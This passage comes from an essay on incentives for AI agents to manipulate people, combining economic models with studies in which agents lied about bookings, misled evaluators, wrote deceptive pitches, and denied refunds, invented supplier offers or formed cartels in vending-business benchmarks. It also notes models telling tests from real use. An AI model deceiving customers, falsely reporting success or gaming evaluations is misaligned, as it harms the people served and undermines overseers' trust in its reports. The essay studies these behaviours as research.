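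Rewarding a symptom of quality can still work. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule depends only on a symptom, yet people improve because working on the cause and the symptom together costs less than faking the symptom alone. Signatures are likewise a symptom of satisfied residents. The cost comparison matters most when every signature earns the same reward, because the agent will then get each one through service or manipulation, whichever costs less.

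### Several measures at once

A designer who can't measure benefit may still be able to make manipulation harder by combining measures. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. In a simplified version, an hour of studying adds two points to each, while an hour of cheating on the test adds three points to the test only, and an hour of copying homework answers adds three to the homework only. An hour of cheating therefore raises either score one and a half times as much as an hour of studying.

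A teacher can still make studying the best choice by giving suitable weight to both the test and the homework. To match the effect of one hour of study, the student would need to spend 40 minutes cheating on the test and 40 minutes copying homework, or 80 minutes in total. If only the test counted, 40 minutes would be enough and the student would cheat. If cheating were more than twice as effective as studying on each, matching the hour would take less than 60 minutes in total, and no weighting would make studying the best choice.

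The mining company could count signatures and also have someone independent ask residents a year later whether they are glad they signed. A good clinic should improve both results, while a misleading letter might increase only the number of signatures. This check fails if one trick works on both measures, such as altering both sets of records. It also requires the evaluator to know roughly how effective each kind of effort is, but an AI may find methods nobody has thought of.

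How much support an agent needs also affects its choice. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who must reach a threshold, such as a credit score. In its main case, manipulation costs less than improvement but tends to raise the score by less. Suppose passing an exam is worth 10 to a student, cheating adds five points at a cost of 1, and studying adds 20 points at a cost of 3. A student who is four points short will cheat, one who is 15 points short will study, and one who is 30 points short will do neither.

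Raising the pass mark by five points makes the first student study too, but a much higher mark would make the second student give up. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates such behaviour sets stricter thresholds for its own benefit, which leads to more improvement. Similarly, an agent that needs two more points of support to win a vote may get them with a few misleading messages, but one that needs 30 may have to offer people something.

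### Benefit before or after manipulation

*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models a designer who can raise what customers are willing to pay a monopoly seller. This costs the designer money, but telling customers how well the product suits them is free. The paper keeps the methods and their costs the same and changes only the designer's aim. Even an agent rewarded for benefits, though, needs some way to measure them.

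A designer who wants the seller to make as much profit as possible tells customers nothing and hypes the product to everyone, until adding another dollar to what someone will pay costs a dollar. The quarry agent set *m* to 1 by the same rule. A designer who wants customers to gain, and measures that gain by how much they valued the product before any hype, gives them some information and manipulates nobody. But manipulation becomes worthwhile again if the designer measures the gain by how much they value the product after the hype.

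That last result is a problem for AI systems trained on user ratings, because people rate the system after it has influenced them. A resident the agent has talked into loving the quarry will probably rate the agent highly. To avoid rewarding this, the designer would need to know what the resident would have thought without the influence.

The result also depends on information being free to provide. In one of Dai and Koh's examples, customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the designer can't provide information. The seller would normally charge 0.50. A designer who wants to help customers can persuade some customers with low valuations to buy, which makes it profitable for the seller to cut the price to about 0.27. Most buyers gain, but some pay more than the product was originally worth to them. The bottom row of the first table therefore assumes that manipulation never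 produces real benefits. Where it does, an agent rewarded only for benefits may still manipulate people.

### An incentive without a cost difference

An agent can also have an incentive to manipulate people even when serving them would cost it no more. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models an online platform that chooses which product to offer a user. Good and bad products cost the platform the same. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults stay hidden for a while. In a mobile game, for example, impressive graphics and easy early wins can hide the faults. AI lets the platform use the behaviour of similar people to predict which products will seem glossy to a user. The user doesn't realise that the platform can do this.

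In the model, a good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth 0, and the platform charges whatever the user thinks the product is worth on average. Suppose the user thinks that a product has an even chance of being good and that half of bad products are glossy at first. The user will initially pay 0.50. If no bad news arrives and gloss lasts a very long time, the user's estimate, and so the price, will rise towards two-thirds.

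The platform knows that a glossy product is worthless and that the user won't find out soon. It estimates a two-thirds chance that a product without gloss is good, which leaves a one-in-three chance that bad news will eventually end that product's sales. The worthless product is therefore the safer source of income while its gloss lasts. If the gloss wears off quickly, bad news about the worthless product is almost certain to arrive soon, and the platform earns more by offering the other one.

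Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra knowledge makes users better off when gloss is short-lived and worse off when it lasts. The platform's profits rise in both cases. When gloss lasts and the platform already has many products that seem about equally good, adding more makes users even worse off, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy product to offer.

The results depend on users not understanding what the platform knows. If users understood this, they could treat any offer other than the product they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would gain nothing from its knowledge. In *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary published by the Brookings Institution, the researchers are unsure whether telling users about this would change their behaviour much, or whether more competition between platforms would reduce manipulation.

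### How a small budget can matter

A shortage of resources is not enough to make an AI manipulate by default. Suppose every $1,000 wins five supporters if spent on service and one if spent on manipulation, with no entry cost for either. An agent with $1,000 and an agent with $1 million both do better by serving. If manipulation won more supporters per dollar, both would do better by manipulating. Similarly, in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the kinds of effort an evaluator can encourage do not depend on how much effort the agent has to spend.

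An entry cost changes this. Suppose the agent must spend $100,000 on a clinic before it can win anyone over by serving:

| Budget | Supporters by serving | Supporters by manipulating |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | 50 |
| $110,000 | 50 | 110 |
| $125,000 | 125 | 125 |
| $200,000 | 500 | 200 |

Below $125,000 the agent manipulates people, and above it the agent serves them. In general:

**switching budget = entry cost × service rate ÷ (service rate − manipulation rate)**

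The rates are supporters won per dollar after the entry cost. If manipulation won four supporters per $1,000 instead of one, the switching budget would be $500,000. If it won five or more, the agent would never switch. A small budget can therefore explain manipulation only where service works better on a large scale. The available estimates suggest that this isn't true of votes, which cost far less to win through persuasion than through public spending. An agent that wanted only votes would probably choose persuasion whatever its budget.

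Manipulation can also be the option that takes more resources to start. If an agent has to give months of good advice before people trust it enough to believe its lies, one with few resources may be able to give the advice but unable to wait that long to benefit from lying. More resources would then make manipulation more likely.

An agent can also avoid the entry cost of service by paying an existing provider. Suppose a clinic will treat residents at a price that wins three supporters per $1,000. An agent with any budget would then rather pay that clinic than manipulate people, and it would build its own only if it had more than $250,000. If no such clinic exists, an agent with $50,000 could try to earn the other $75,000 it needs to reach the switching budget. At a profit of $4.80 per tax consultation, it would have to sell 15,625 of them. An AI could do that if enough people wanted the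 help, but probably not in time for next week's council meeting.

### Which resource is scarce

An AI can be short of different kinds of resources, with different effects. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) lists what an owner can give or refuse a personal AI agent, including a stronger model, more computing for each task, more memory and permission to use tools. Some of these affect service and manipulation about equally, since helpful and misleading words take the same amount of computing to write.

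Difficult work is an exception. Su ran two models on 60 tasks, for 240 runs. On the hardest type of task, a policy that gave the agents more resources raised their success rate from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the price. An agent without those resources will fail more often, but it can still claim to have succeeded. In Su's theoretical model, an agent that earns a bonus for unverified successes always reports success. A false report takes only a few words, however hard the task was. This is probably the clearest case in which a shortage of computing power favours manipulation over service.

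An agent with money can usually pay people to do physical work, so one with neither money nor a body is in a much weaker position than one that lacks only a body.

Time is harder to replace. If the council votes on Friday, the agent can't open a clinic by then even with $10 million, but it can send every resident a misleading letter. It could also send every household a payment, where that is lawful. A deadline favours whatever works quickly, including manipulation that doesn't depend on months of earned trust.

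Having more time can favour either service or manipulation. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which people face repeated evaluations. Because real improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming doesn't, the evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. But Carroll and colleagues point out that longer planning also creates more opportunities for manipulation. For example, a recommender system might make someone addicted over hundreds of posts, which it couldn't do with one.

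Permission may be the most important limit on AI agents that work for companies. An agent might be free to write to residents but need a manager's approval to spend $500. In Su's model, a task that requires more authority than the agent has almost always fails, and extra computing doesn't help. Without approval, the agent in this example can only write to the residents, but it can still do so honestly.

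The manager also becomes a tempting target, because misleading one person could give the agent access to the company's whole budget. A designer can respond by limiting what the agent says or whom it contacts. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should restrict workers' outside activities most when they can't easily measure and reward the work they want. The same reasoning supports tight limits on an agent whose benefit to residents is hard to measure. An agent may need fewer restrictions in an area where anyone can test the results, such as programming.

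### Having an incentive and acting on it

Researchers can look for an incentive before a system has done anything. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how a system's decisions affect the world and its reward. In one example, a system chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Because the system's choice of posts can affect its reward through the user's opinions, the system can have an incentive to change those opinions.

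The diagram shows where such an incentive is possible, but not how large it is or whether the system can exploit it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including outcomes that an agent can't feasibly bring about. The effort required also matters. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends in some way on what they do. If influencing people is too difficult to be worthwhile, the system will probably have no such incentive.

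Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. A designer can remove it by preventing the system from affecting people or by penalising influence heavily, which amounts to raising *p* in the small model. The designer can hide it by training the system as if its posts had no effect on opinions. The system then has no reason to choose posts for that effect, but the posts it chooses may still change people's minds. Both methods require the designer to identify the right causes and effects, which is difficult in a real system because beliefs and preferences are hard to separate.

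Telling a system about a reward may not give it an incentive. Su also added statements about incentives to the models' prompts, with no detectable effect on how many tasks they completed successfully. Su argues that a real incentive has to depend on verified results and change what the agent can do or gain. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and it didn't measure manipulation, so it is weak evidence about whether a threatened penalty would deter an agent from misleading people.

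An AI may also fail to act on a real incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons: limited data, too little training, low capacity, and training that settles on a merely adequate strategy. If the quarry agent never tries a discouraging remark during training, it can't learn that such remarks lead to easier instructions. With more training, it could try one and learn this, even if the reward stayed the same. Conversely, a language model trained on text written by people may copy their manipulative habits even when it gains nothing by doing so.

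## What AI systems do when manipulation is the easier route

An incentive to manipulate people matters only if AI systems act on it. Several research teams have tested whether they do by letting a system succeed either by helping someone or by only seeming to help. Many of the systems learned to seem helpful without helping. The cause is less clear, because a lie that takes less effort than real help may also earn a better rating, follow from an instruction to win, or be part of a role the system is playing in a simulation.

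### Training for approval

An assistant that books flights can please a customer by making the booking or by claiming to have made it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot a booking tool that always returned an error. Another language model played the customers, who could not see the tool and gave the chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbot, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, behaved well at first. But customers tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, and after a few rounds of training on the ratings, the chatbot was reporting bookings it had not made. Sometimes it tried to talk customers out of travelling, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

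Saving effort can't explain this lie, because admitting the error takes as few words as hiding it, and no amount of work could have produced a real booking. The two replies differed in their ratings. Because the tool never worked, the experiment also can't show whether the chatbot would have made real bookings if it could, or how much work it would have done before lying instead.

In another of the team's tests, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to use clues about each user's character to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sound advice. Both kinds of reply take the same effort to write, so again the reward explains the behavior better than the effort does.

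Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce manipulation, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to steer customers away from booking at all, a form of manipulation that was still rewarded.

All these users were simulated, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a milder version of the problem with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, with more pay for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes for each answer and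 ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or quoting selectively from the passage. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

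Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness rather than approval. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Only the reward had changed, so the approval reward must have caused much of the misleading.

The difficulty of answering correctly may also have mattered. Correct answers would usually have earned approval too, and the models could evidently learn to give more of them. But they mostly learned to make their answers look right, which suggests that this was easier to learn. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary the difficulty of the questions while keeping the reward the same.

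A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the part of the model's training that limited flattery.

### Training to win customers, votes and clicks

Markets also reward approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles to work from, and told them to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winner. In the version of the training shown here, the model also learned to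 predict what the audience thought of each message.

The gain in the table is how far above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with the untrained version. Deception means misrepresenting the product in the sales task, and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
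| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but the published summary makes the tradeoff between performance and deception look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised deception by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

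Deception also explains little of the success. Llama misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its sales pitches after training. If all of those pitches won, and half would have won anyway, deception would account for 1.3 of the 5.9 points gained, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. In Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, the same calculation gives at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points. Exaggerations that the researchers' automatic check did not flag could add to both figures. The improvement in sales also held with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

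The models couldn't improve the product, the candidate or the news, so they could serve the audience only by writing a clearer honest message, which would have taken no more effort than a false one. The most likely cause of the deception is therefore a reward based on the audience's choice, regardless of accuracy. Even that reward doesn't always increase deception, since Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

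### With a goal, and without one

None of this shows how often a model manipulates people when nobody has trained it for approval or sales in this way. Researchers call this frequency the model's propensity and distinguish it from efficacy, which is how well the attempts work. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in their study of Gemini 3 Pro. The version with only a covert goal used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies about public policy, although the researchers had told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

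The model gained nothing by succeeding, and an honest argument would have been no harder to write. The covert goal may have been enough to cause some manipulation, but the study can't confirm this because it didn't test the model without one.

Compared with one-sided cards, the model was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health. In health, people who talked to the version without the manipulative instruction were less likely to become surer of their initial preference than people who read the cards. This may be partly because the cards worked unusually well in health, where they appeared as reviews from focus groups. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the model did better in finance because it manipulated people more.

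Results in one country were also a poor predictor of results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less than those of other participants, but Indian participants were more willing to act or give up money.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that the model used more manipulative cues with simulated people than with real ones. That is a reason to doubt the exact rates in any study that relies on simulated users, including the two that trained models on simulated ratings and choices.

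Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) conducted the most thorough audit of AI persuasion in everyday conversation, *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had asked on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. The models were not told to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques, compared with 63.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions.

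The audit measures persuasion in the broad sense, and much of what it found is not manipulation. The most common technique in the models' replies was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of them. A reasoned explanation is a service to someone who asks how vaccines work. A long reply also has more room for techniques than a one-line comment. Negative emotional appeals were more common in the human comments, and only people used threats.

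Flattery is harder to rule out. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement may be what a distressed person needs, or it may endorse a bad decision, and the audit did not check which. Qwen3 relied more on affirmation and positive emotion than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. The models received the same prompts, so this difference probably comes from how each developer trained its model.

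### Running a business for profit

For an agent that runs a business, making a promise is cheaper than paying a refund. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) used a simulated vending-machine business to test whether agents could manage a long task without losing track of it, not whether they were honest. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, scores agents by their bank balance after a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers among the difficulties added in this version.

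Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 exploited customers and suppliers, according to the website Claude World. It promised a customer a refund but never sent it, after reasoning about what even a reply would cost. At the end of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and said this had saved hundreds of dollars. It also got a 40% discount from a supplier after falsely claiming that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone.

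This is the best evidence that a system can manipulate people because it is cheaper, since the agent could have sent the refund and apparently decided it wasn't worth the money. But the prompt had told it to do whatever it took to make money, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that their trained chatbot nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

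Later models have varied a good deal:

- In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive version of the test. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with "clean tactics" while its rival lied to suppliers and denied refunds.
- In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of its predecessors' deception in Claude Opus 4.8, although that model still joined price cartels and earned less.
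- In June, the deception returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper rival offer to bargain with a supplier. In another of the company's simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 for Opus 4.8.
- In July, Claude Opus 5 also invented rival offers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs.

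The most recent results on deception come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). None of the three models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Each model started with $500, and the average year-end balances were $9,235 for Opus 5.5, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

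Even here, it isn't clear that deception increases earnings. GPT-5.5 won without it, while Opus 5.5 used it and still earned less than Opus 5. Honesty appears to have cost Opus 4.8 money, but Anthropic's system card (the safety report that comes with a model) gives another reason for its lower earnings, its weakness at handling agents who tried to exploit it. With only about six runs per model, a modest gain from lying would be hard to detect.

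All the models had the same goal and could manipulate people about equally easily, yet some deceived people and others apparently did not. So neither the ease of manipulation nor the instruction can be the whole explanation. Training must have made some models more likely than others to deceive people when they had the opportunity.

The setting may encourage deception. Bluffing a supplier in a game harms nobody. Anthropic's guidance for Claude says that it is generally acceptable to exploit a mistake in a training environment, but warns that such environments can be hard to tell from real use. A model that recognised the simulation might lie there and behave honestly in a real shop, or do the reverse. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

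Andon Labs has since moved to real customers with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents invent businesses and try to make a profit. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, which removed some of the easiest ways to exploit people. Serving strangers for profit was evidently difficult, at least in three days, but the results don't show whether the agents would have manipulated people under looser rules.

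### What developers report

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5's overall score for misaligned behaviour was 2.3, better than Opus 4.8's and Fable 5's. Five days after the release, Andon Labs published its account of how the same model had invented offers and ignored complaints.

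Both findings could be right. Anthropic's figure comes from its standard audits, whereas the vending test puts a model under pressure to make money against competitors. If a model deceives people mainly when it gains from doing so, an average over many ordinary situations will obscure that pattern. Someone who wants help with an essay would learn more from the audits than from the vending test, which is more relevant to using Opus 5 as a purchasing agent.

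Standard tests can miss flattery for the same reason. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots published tests for flattery and toxic language, and the harmful versions often scored about the same as before training. The version that had learned to target 2% of users showed no difference. Some versions given extra safety training scored better than the original model but still harmed the users they targeted.

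A developer can also report how well a model's manipulation works (efficacy) without reporting how often the model manipulates (propensity). Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro included results on manipulation, but the rates at which the model used manipulative cues were only published later, by Akbulut and colleagues. A model card should report both measures because they often didn't rise and fall together.

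### An experiment to separate the causes

Wen and colleagues changed the reward and kept the task the same. To test whether AI systems manipulate people more when real service is harder, researchers would need to vary that difficulty and keep the reward fixed. They could reuse the booking assistant but give it a tool that works.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a satisfied customer. Making a real booking takes a number of easy, identical steps, and the agent loses one point for each. Falsely reporting success takes no steps, but one in four false reports is discovered and loses the agent 20 points, so a false report earns 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5 points on average. Admitting failure earns nothing.

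| Steps per booking | Value of a real booking | Value of a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 |

Researchers would assign the number of steps at random. An agent that lies to avoid extra work should make real bookings at one and three steps and start lying before seven. If it lies equally often at every number of steps, the extra work is not the reason. The steps have to stay easy, because a harder task would also produce honest mistakes. The researchers would also need to check that the tool's output clearly showed whether the booking went through.

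Three further changes would test the other explanations. If a flawed reward causes the false reports, they should nearly disappear when the agent earns points only for verified bookings. If an instruction causes them, they should fall when the prompt no longer tells the agent to do whatever it takes. If they come from role-play, they should change when the same agent handles real, inexpensive bookings, with staff checking each one before a customer relies on it.

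The causes may also work together. Under the reward model in the previous section, making manipulation easier leads to more of it only if it is already rewarded. If so, false reports would increase with the number of steps when the system gets points for satisfaction, and stay near zero when it gets points only for verified bookings. Experiments should therefore test combinations of causes, because changing one at a time could miss this effect.

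Distinguishing a 10% rate of false reports from a 15% rate would take about 700 conversations in each group, which is affordable at a few cents per conversation. If the agents learn during the experiment, researchers would also have to repeat the training several times at each cost, because whether agents learn to lie in a single run may depend on luck.

The same set-up could test whether a shortage of resources makes an AI manipulate by default. Every booking would take three steps, and some agents would have 100 points to spend while others had only two. The agents with 100 points would do best by making real bookings. Those with two points couldn't complete a booking, so they would have to choose between a false report worth 5 and an honest admission worth nothing. If they lied much more often than the agents with 100 points, the shortage would be the cause. If they mostly admitted that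 they couldn't make the booking, a lack of resources would not be enough to make them manipulate people, even when lying scores higher.
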